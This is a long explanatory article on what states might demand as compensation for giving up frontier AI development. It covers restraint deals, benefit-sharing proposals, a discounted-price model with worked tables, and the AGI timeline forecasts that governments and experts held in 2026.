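# How AGI Timelines and Discount Rates Change the Price of AI Restraint

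## What it means to pay a state for AI restraint

AI restraint is a state's verifiable agreement not to develop frontier AI, either temporarily or permanently. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at any given time. A government might accept restraint because it fears what such systems could do, because stronger governments press it to, or because other states offer it something of value in return. In the last case, the price of restraint is how much those states would have to offer. No government has yet paid another to forgo frontier AI, and the idea exists only in policy papers and draft treaties. Any estimate of the price therefore has to rest on reasoning about what a state would lose, and when.

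### What the state gives up

The obligation could be fairly narrow. Most proposals set the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model, partly because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. How much a state loses depends heavily on where the limit is set. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds for control ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Forethought's later *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts the threshold at 10²⁷, a million times the lowest of these. A state can keep a sizeable AI industry if it stays under 10²⁷, but it could train almost no modern language model under 10²¹.

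Under most of these schemes, the state could still use AI and buy it from abroad. It would give up its own frontier programme and whatever it expected to gain from having one when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The forgone gain is smaller than the whole economic value of AGI, because a country that abstains can still rent a foreign model for its hospitals and factories. It loses only the added benefits of owning a model, which include the profits, the military uses that no supplier would sell, and independence from the supplier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that leading AI states could use their control to extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now.

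It is also uncertain whether the state would have developed frontier AI without the deal. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports a survey of foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the survey, 46 percent expect the ability to develop frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54 percent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If the 46 percent are right, most governments that agree to give up a frontier programme would never have had one, so their restraint ought to be cheap.

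### What others could offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible offers by stage of production: the resources for developing AI (chips, data, trained people), access to finished systems, and a share of the money. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) considers what the United States in particular could offer. He adds military protection, in extreme cases under the American nuclear umbrella, and a say in decisions about developing and deploying the leading systems.

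Each of these offers has different drawbacks as payment for restraint. A state can often use the same chips to run models and to train them, so a payment in computing power may supply the means of breaking the deal. Justen suggests offering compute that only runs existing models, or chips with built-in limits on training. Access to a model that stays on the provider's servers is easier to police, since the provider can monitor it and cut it off at any time, but a cautious recipient will therefore value it at less than its market price. Money is the most flexible of the offers, though it may do little for a government whose main worry is its security.

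Justen separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. Justen admits that the line is blurry, because a large enough irrevocable gift of money also shifts power. A state that gives up its whole advanced AI programme may well want power in exchange. Justen's example is China, which might fear that the United States would break its word, keep the technology and leave China with little in return for stopping. The argument seems strong for a rival of the United States, but it is much weaker for a country that already relies on American protection and has no frontier laboratory to close.

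### The least a state would accept

A homeowner who would refuse any offer below 300,000 has a reservation price of 300,000. A state's reservation price is the least compensation, in present value, for which it would accept restraint. The bargaining range is the gap between that price and the most the payer would offer. If the payer's maximum is below the state's reservation price, no deal is possible.

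A state's reservation price depends on what would happen without a deal. If part of the offer is cheap access to AI that the market would have supplied anyway, that part is worth nothing as an inducement. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among the main objections to benefit-sharing. A state will settle for less if refusing means losing its trade in AI products. A government that believes frontier AI could kill its citizens also gains something from restraint itself, provided that others hold back too, so its reservation price could in principle be zero.

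"In present value" means that future gains and losses are discounted. A government values a gain less the later it arrives, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down future gains and losses. The present value of a future sum is that sum divided by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. At 3 percent, 100 in ten years is worth 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about 74 today. At 10 percent, it is worth about 39. So if two governments expect this same gain in ten years, the one that discounts at 10 percent would give it up for little more than half of what the one that discounts at 3 percent would ask. Compensation that arrives later is discounted too. A share in the profits of AGI pays out only once AGI exists, so a government with a high discount rate will mark it down just as heavily as the gain it is giving up.

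The number of years of waiting to count depends on the government's timeline, meaning its belief about when AGI will arrive. A timeline is best stated as a probability for each year. A hypothetical government might see a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2033 and an 80 percent chance by 2045. Summarising that as "AGI in 2033" hides the real possibility that it comes within two years or takes more than twenty. Timelines also depend on how AGI is defined. Forethought, a research organisation, defines it as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Someone using that definition will give a later date than someone using a looser one, even if they agree entirely about the technology.

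### Two kinds of deal

Proposals for restraint take two forms that are easily confused. In an abstention deal, a few states abstain while others continue, whereas in a joint pause, all the leading states stop together. The two could require very different payments.

Forethought describes an abstention deal in which a founding group would build AGI in one shared project. The group would consist of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip-making such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy into the project, or they could stay outside, stop training frontier models and receive benefits in return. Somebody still gets AGI under this deal, so there is a windfall to pay from, but the abstaining state has to live alongside whoever holds the technology. Justen points out that sufficiently advanced AI might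 let its owner break nearly any commitment with little consequence. The payer therefore has the least need to keep its promise when the largest payments fall due.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a joint pause among the NATO members and China through a common upper limit on training compute, which the parties raise in steps. "Pause" is slightly too strong a word, because better data and algorithms would still improve models under the limit. No signatory collects the windfall from AGI in the meantime, so there is no new wealth to share. Each state loses mostly time, and its main compensation is that its rivals are held to the same limit.

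The loss is not equal, though. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the leader would risk that advantage under a common limit. Side payments could offset such differences. They could also bring in states that have not signed, since Finke allows for such states retaining a small but real capacity to build frontier AI. Finke expects the signatories to put pressure on these states. The signatories could pay them instead, which may cost less than it would in an abstention deal because the signatories would be restraining themselves too.

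### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are not negotiating either kind of deal in public. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The most concrete result, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit what either country develops.

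*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met with large disputes over AI chips and export controls still unsettled. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). American policy thus makes China's frontier programme slower and more expensive, but offers China nothing for stopping it. Looser chip controls could one day serve as payment, although, as already mentioned, chips can train models. Such an offer may also be losing its value to China. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply.

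Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to secure during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
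- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no request for states to give up frontier development and no mention of compensation. Britain offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, but this benefit is not tied to restraint.

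Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The experts in Brandt and Segal's survey likewise saw an agreement between those two countries as the most likely route to binding rules, though Brandt and Segal call that prospect dim. More than 70 percent of the experts named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, governments may end up bargaining over restraint in a hurry, and it would help to have worked out a reasonable price beforehand.

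### Benefit-sharing as an inducement

Much of the writing on benefit-sharing is about development aid and fairness, and has no bearing on restraint. A smaller part treats shared benefits as a reason for states to sign agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) found that past international security agreements outside AI often offer members clear benefits so that they join and stay. The usual model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

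The early AI proposals borrowed the principle of paying states for restraint but did not specify amounts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested that a shared body could offer access to safe AI to countries that accept stricter regulation or limit their military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a multinational AI project that would attract countries on the sidelines of the race mainly by giving members influence over the technology and a share of its proceeds. The draft text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) has one sentence on the subject, which commits the parties to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally but names no sum or date.

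Forethought comes closest to naming a price for restraint. States that stop frontier training would receive cheap, restricted access to the models of its proposed AI project, trade in AI products, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan also reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally by country and half by population. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 150 countries qualified and the project were worth $10 trillion, a country with 1 percent of their combined population would hold about 0.08 percent of the project, worth a little over $8 billion.

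The country would receive the same $8 billion whether it had a serious AI laboratory or none at all. This flat formula probably overpays the many states with little to give up and underpays the few with a real chance of reaching the frontier, whose restraint matters most. Like any other country, those few would also lose all AI-related trade if they stayed outside the arrangement. The Forethought note says that the plan's specifics are almost certainly off and offers them for others to criticise.

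A more basic objection is that sharing could make matters worse. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share makes losing the race less harmful, and so gives a lagging state less reason to compete. But they also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and draws a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The effect presumably depends largely on what is shared, since cash and monitored access help a state train a rival model less than chips and algorithms do. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a leading state could break its promise, leaving recipients who had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before.

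None of these proposals explains how to calculate what compensation would be enough for a particular state. An analyst first has to specify how AGI's arrival date affects the price, identify the forecast the government acts on, and judge whether the country could still catch up. The analyst then has to estimate the country's discount rate, correct for leaders who may lose office, and calculate the price under competing forecasts. The agreement also requires tracking the temptation to renege as AI gets cheaper, choosing how long restraint should last (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement and the proposal called Plan A offer models), tying compensation to observed progress, and revising the price when forecasts or governments change.

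## How the arrival date enters the price

A state that gives up frontier AI loses a chance at a future gain. Its reservation price starts from the size of that gain, discounted for the wait and for the risk that the state would never have reached the frontier in time. Savings on development lower the price further, as does any danger the state avoids because others hold back too. The arrival date of AGI affects all of these terms, but not all in the same direction.

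### Building the formula

The prize (V) is what a state expects to gain, on the date AGI arrives, from having its own frontier programme. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the first country to build AGI a payoff A and the other country a payoff B from using its rival's AGI. A state that abstained would still get B, so its prize is A minus B. If A were 150 and B were 50, the prize would be 100, the value used in all the examples below. The units could be billions of dollars.

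The next term discounts the prize for the wait. If AGI is T years away and the state's discount rate is r, the prize is worth V · e^(−rT) today, where e is about 2.718. Dividing by (1 + r) once for each year gives almost the same answer, but the exponential is easier to work with.

A latecomer also has to reach the frontier before AGI arrives. The simplest assumption is that it has the same chance of succeeding each year until it succeeds. If k is the catch-up rate, its chance of reaching the frontier within T years is 1 − e^(−kT). With k at 0.1, that chance is about 10 percent within one year, 39 percent within five and 63 percent within ten.

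Multiplying the three terms gives the simplest version of the price:

P = V · e^(−rT) · (1 − e^(−kT))

This is a teaching model made for this reference, with illustrative numbers. It borrows from economists' models of patent races, in which firms spend money to invent something first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the same approach to AI laboratories and traces it to work by Loury and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz around 1980.

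The full price subtracts the development costs that the state saves (S) and the danger it avoids because others also hold back (D):

P = V · e^(−rT) · (1 − e^(−kT)) − S − D

Suppose AGI is ten years away, r is 3 percent and k is 0.1. The first part of the formula comes to about 47. If a frontier programme would cost 2 a year until AGI arrives, S is about 17 in present value and the price falls to 30. The savings lower the price substantially because they are certain and begin at once, while the prize is distant and the state may never win it.

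Saved costs can reduce the price to zero, but only D can make it negative. A state that expects a programme to cost more than it is worth would not run one anyway, so an agreement saves it nothing.

### Where the price peaks

A later arrival date makes the prize worth less today but gives a latecomer more time to win it. The table shows the result for a prize of 100 and a catch-up rate of 0.1, leaving out S and D.

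| Years until AGI | Chance of catching up | Price at r = 3% | Price at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 39% | 34 | 24 |
| 10 | 63% | 47 | 23 |
| 15 | 78% | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 86% | 47 | 12 |
| 30 | 95% | 39 | 5 |

Both prices rise and then fall. To find the peak, consider what happens when the arrival date moves slightly further away. The chance of catching up grows at a rate of k · e^(−kT) a year, while discounting removes a fraction r of the price each year. The price stops rising when these two effects balance:

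k · e^(−kT) = r · (1 − e^(−kT))

Collecting the terms in e^(−kT) gives (k + r) · e^(−kT) = r, which is the same as e^(kT) = 1 + k/r. Taking logarithms gives the arrival date at which the price is highest:

T* = ln(1 + k/r) / k

With k at 0.1, the peak is at about 14.7 years for a state that discounts at 3 percent and 6.9 years for one that discounts at 10 percent.

People often claim that states give up less by renouncing AGI while it is still far off. Abraham and colleagues formalize this claim as a game in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the chance of arrival in each round is low. If countries fix their strategies at the outset, this holds only if careful development also has a higher payoff than fast development before AGI arrives. The two countries in the model also start level, so neither needs the extra time to catch up.

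For a latecomer, a later AGI arrival lowers the price of restraint only beyond the date at which that price peaks. A state that discounts at 3 percent would ask about the same price whether it expected AGI in five years or in thirty-five. At 10 percent, the price at five years matches the price at just over nine, then drops quickly. Long timelines therefore make restraint cheap mainly for governments with high discount rates.

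A state already at the frontier has no catching up to do, so its price falls steadily as the expected arrival date moves later. The same change in forecast can therefore move a leader's price and a latecomer's in opposite directions. Suppose both discount at 3 percent and bring their forecasts forward from fifteen years to five. The leader's price rises from 64 to 86, while the latecomer's falls from 50 to 34.

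The peak can come no later than 1/r, which T* approaches as k gets smaller. This limit is about 33 years at a 3 percent discount rate and ten years at 10 percent. Beyond that point, a longer timeline lowers the price for any state in this model, however slowly it is catching up.

### Using the whole forecast

The right method is to calculate the price for each possible arrival year, multiply each price by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and add up the results. The possibility that AGI never arrives adds nothing to the total. Putting a government's average guess for the arrival date into the formula instead can give the wrong price.

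A government might see a 50 percent chance of AGI in five years and a 50 percent chance in thirty-five, an average of twenty years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the price of restraint is 47 if AGI arrives in twenty years, but 34 if it arrives in either five or thirty-five. The correct price is therefore 34, and a payer who used the average date would offer 13 too much.

At a 10 percent discount rate, using a single date understates the price instead. The price is 24 if AGI comes in five years and 3 if it comes in thirty-five, which averages about 13, while the single date gives 12. This gap is small, but it grows when the average date is later, because an impatient government's price then comes almost entirely from the chance that AGI arrives early. Such a government could describe AGI as far off and still have good reason to refuse a low offer.

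### When the price is negative

A state with a negative price would accept restraint for nothing, and might pay for it. Whether the price can be negative depends largely on what other states do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rivals that each choose between pausing and advancing. In the worked example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two would split equally in a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

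These numbers give two very different prices for the same country, depending on whether it alone stops or both do.

| | Rival keeps going | Rival pauses too |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control given up | 1.2 | 0 |
| Development costs saved | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Danger avoided | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Price of restraint | 0.4 | −1.5 |

In an abstention deal, the country needs compensation of 0.4. In a joint pause, it keeps its share of control, faces much less danger and gains 1.5 without any payment. Inspections strict enough to deter cheating at the start would reduce that gain by about 0.86 but not eliminate it. Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the example shows only that a negative price is possible.

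Even the small figure for danger avoided in the abstention deal may be too high. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which a catastrophe would hit every country equally, whoever caused it. A country that waits faces the same danger as one that races, so the danger, however large, cancels out of its decision. In that case D is zero unless others also hold back. Gan gets 0.2 by assuming that two racers are more dangerous than one. Tan's assumption seems more accurate for a small programme far behind the frontier, and Gan's for a close rival whose presence makes the leader hurry.

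Tan's result applies to a race already under way. Abraham and colleagues find that, before a race starts, two countries can settle on careful development if the shared harm from a risky AGI exceeds what either would expect to gain by racing. The countries can also settle on racing, because each would still want to race if it expected the other to.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to do better by pausing than by racing to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state does better to pause alongside its rival if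 a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival keeps racing, the threshold rises to about 8.9. Both thresholds are higher for a state that is behind, because it gains more from cutting corners.

A government whose fears lie between the two thresholds would join a mutual pause without payment but would not stop alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. Money does little to solve it, since each government mainly needs assurance that the other has stopped.

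Middle powers are the most likely to have a negative price. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b argues that they can't seriously compete in the race and can't on their own make the superpowers halt, yet they could lose their sovereignty or their survival to the outcome. Their prize is close to zero, and D could be large if the superpowers stop too. They would still have a reason to ask for money, because a payer can't observe their true price.

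### Where the model goes wrong

The formula treats the prize as fixed, but experts disagree about its size and it may change over time. Tan assumes that the second country to reach AGI gets almost nothing. Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff and allow that it might do better than the first by learning from its efforts. If the prize grows with the economy at 2 percent a year, a state that discounts at 3 percent behaves as if its rate were 1 percent, and its peak moves from 14.7 years to 24. The prize could also shrink if frontier AI spreads as widely as most experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expect, because owning a model would then be less of an advantage. If it shrank by 5 percent a year, the peak would come at about eight years.

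A frontier programme may also earn money before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues account for these returns, but the teaching model includes only the costs. With AGI thirty years away and a discount rate of 3 percent, the price would rise from 39 to 58 if a programme earned 1 a year more than it cost. This is probably the most important omission for anyone who hopes to buy restraint cheaply on long timelines, because a state gives up more earnings the longer it waits.

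AGI is also unlikely to arrive on a single day. In his paper on AI laboratories, Gan uses an 18-month takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If that period begins in fifteen years, the price hardly depends on whether its start or its end counts as the arrival date. If it begins in two years, that choice moves the price from 17 to 27 at a 3 percent discount rate. The simple formula is therefore least reliable for governments that expect AGI soon.

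The discount rate also depends on the forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect either great wealth or extinction from AI have less reason to save, which pushes up real interest rates. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find a similar link between existential risk and impatience. A government that starts to expect AGI sooner may therefore also become more impatient. With AGI five years away, a rise in the discount rate from 3 to 10 percent would cut the price from 34 to 24.

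Uncertainty about the discount rate makes distant payoffs worth more today than they would be at the average rate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the lowest plausible rate has the most influence over long periods, according to a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. If an analyst thinks that 3 and 10 percent are equally likely, a payoff of 100 in thirty years is worth about 23 today on average, compared with 14 at a flat 6.5 percent, the midpoint.

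The weakest assumption is probably the constant catch-up rate. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A latecomer would then have limited time to catch up. If it had only five years, its chance of catching up would never rise above 39 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, its price would peak when AGI is five years away instead of 14.7. With AGI fifteen years away, it would ask for 25, half of what the simple formula gives.

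The rate also varies greatly between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest actor would likely need a couple of years. Both estimates assume the leaders have stopped advancing, so they overstate how fast anyone could catch a leader that keeps going.

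Spending also changes the catch-up rate. In Gan's model of two rival countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival date earlier. The effect may be modest, since in Gan's paper on laboratories, cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

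An analyst should therefore use the catch-up rate a state would achieve with the spending it would choose without a deal, and subtract that spending. A state that expects an offer might build data centres partly to raise its price. It may also need to be a credible competitor to get any offer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies deals in which a leader shares technology with a laggard in return for restraint. It finds that when the rewards of leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

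## Finding out which AGI timeline a government acts on

The AGI arrival date in the price formula should be the one the recipient government expects. An analyst who uses a personal forecast instead learns only what restraint would be worth to a government that shared that forecast.

Expert forecasts are easy to find, but officials may not believe them, and policy may lag behind what officials believe. A defence minister might privately expect AGI by 2032 while the ministry still orders equipment on a fifteen-year schedule. A payer needs to know both. The minister's belief affects the minimum the government would accept in a negotiation. The schedule helps predict what the state would do without a deal, including how much it would spend to catch up.

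### What officials and experts expected in 2026

The most direct evidence about officials comes from the United States. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government. The median best guess across all respondents for the arrival of AGI was 2032.

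Eighty percent of the respondents gave 2035 or earlier as their best guess for when AGI will arrive. The average probability these practitioners would give to AGI by 2035 is probably lower than 80 percent, because someone whose best guess is 2032 may still see a substantial chance that AGI comes after 2035.

The Institute recruited through professional networks and sent 350 invitations. According to the paper, the sample may overrepresent people who already think AI is important, and the results probably do not carry over to other countries. The sample also mixes serving officials with former ones, who no longer make policy. A typical American official may well expect AGI later than 2032.

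Experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

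The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The experts' overall median is then about 2057.

At the other extreme is the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. But Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published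 in November 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | 2027 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2047, if before 2100 |
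| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differing definitions explain some of this spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stayed the same, asking the question differently changed the answers by ten to fifteen years. Erdil is more sceptical than the AI Futures Project, but Erdil's date for full automation is still 76 years earlier than the survey's median.

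The gap between the American practitioners and the expert panel is harder to explain by differences in wording, because "all domains" is, if anything, broader than the panel's definition, which leaves out physical work. The practitioners may have had a looser definition in mind than the words suggest, or they may expect faster progress. The published results don't show which, so an analyst should treat 2032 as a rough guide.

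### How far a careful forecast can move

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public and explains why, so its record shows how quickly a well-informed government might change its mind. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the project's AI 2027 scenario described roughly what its authors thought most likely. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the single most likely year earlier than the median, so setting the scenario in 2027 did not imply that its authors saw an even chance of AGI by then.

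Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its dates back. The Guardian's headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for humanity's possible destruction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that some of the coverage compared an old most-likely date with a new median, which exaggerates any delay. A foreign ministry that follows forecasts through the press could easily make the same mistake.

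The dates then moved the other way. The table gives the median dates of two group members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
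| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder moved two years earlier in about eight months. By November, Lifland expected the harder milestone at least two years before the date forecast in August for the easier one.

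New measurements drove most of these changes. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) concluded that this length was doubling about every four months, down from an earlier assumption of five and a half. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These gave similar dates, which made the forecasters a little more confident.

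Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August they had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, even in their most aggressive forecast. They call METR's estimate the biggest single influence on their revision, though it is loose. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Their other methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

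### Were the forecasts too slow?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the past 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

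Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

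Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A finance ministry that watches those figures could reasonably conclude that little has changed, while a science ministry that watches AI's progress in mathematics concludes that a lot has.

Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that reach to 2050, and most of the scores concern benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is can expect rapid gains on them and still have a long timeline. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company. Todd's results are therefore stronger evidence against people who expected slow progress on benchmarks than against people who doubt that benchmarks show how close AGI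 is.

Todd's scoring suggests which way governments will revise their AGI timelines, though it doesn't show what any government believes. Officials who took their dates from expert panels in 2025 have since seen AI advance faster than those panels forecast, so more of them will probably move their dates earlier than will move them later.

### Reading plans, budgets and statements

An analyst without a survey of a government's officials has to infer its AGI timeline from what it publishes, what it spends and what its leaders say.

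National plans are useful because they contain dates and ministries follow them. But they also cover everything a government might want, so a mention of AGI proves little about when planners expect it. Plans are also slow to change, and one from early 2026 cannot reflect what planners learned later that year.

Spending is harder to fake, and a government that expected AGI within three years would presumably buy computing power and concentrate it in a few places. But a government may expect AGI soon and still not spend this way. In the United States, private companies pay for frontier AI development, so Washington can expect AGI soon without budgeting for it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. A country under export controls may also expect AGI soon but be unable to buy the chips.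 Heavy spending is ambiguous too, since a government may subsidise chip factories for ordinary industrial or military reasons.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the most likely to be misread. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Officials who now use the term may be following that order rather than predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

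Officials also say how much AI matters without saying when they expect AGI to arrive. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a set of interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls Treasury Secretary Bessent saying that if America loses AI to China, it is all over. Bessent was describing the size of the prize (V), not the arrival date (T), so a government could share his view and still expect AGI in 2045.

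Some officials take their AGI dates from AI companies, whose statements can be vague. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear how likely the company thinks this is. Only some of Anthropic's wording suggests a probability above 50 percent.

Britain's statements and policy seem to imply different timelines. When the prime minister proposed the Manchester Compact in November, he warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Yet Britain plans to pursue the compact through its G20 presidency in 2027. A government that firmly expected self-improving AI that year would probably want an agreement sooner, though Britain may have chosen the G20 because it is the first forum it will chair.

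The American survey contains a similar mismatch. Its respondents, whose median date for AGI is 2032, describe institutions that work to a slower timetable. When asked what the national security community fails to understand about AI, they most often named the speed of change. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote.

A government that expects to be offered payment for restraint also has a reason to misstate its timeline. Whether it would claim an earlier or later date depends on its position, because an earlier AGI raises the price of restraint for a leader but can lower it for a latecomer. Evidence from before anyone mentioned payment is therefore more reliable.

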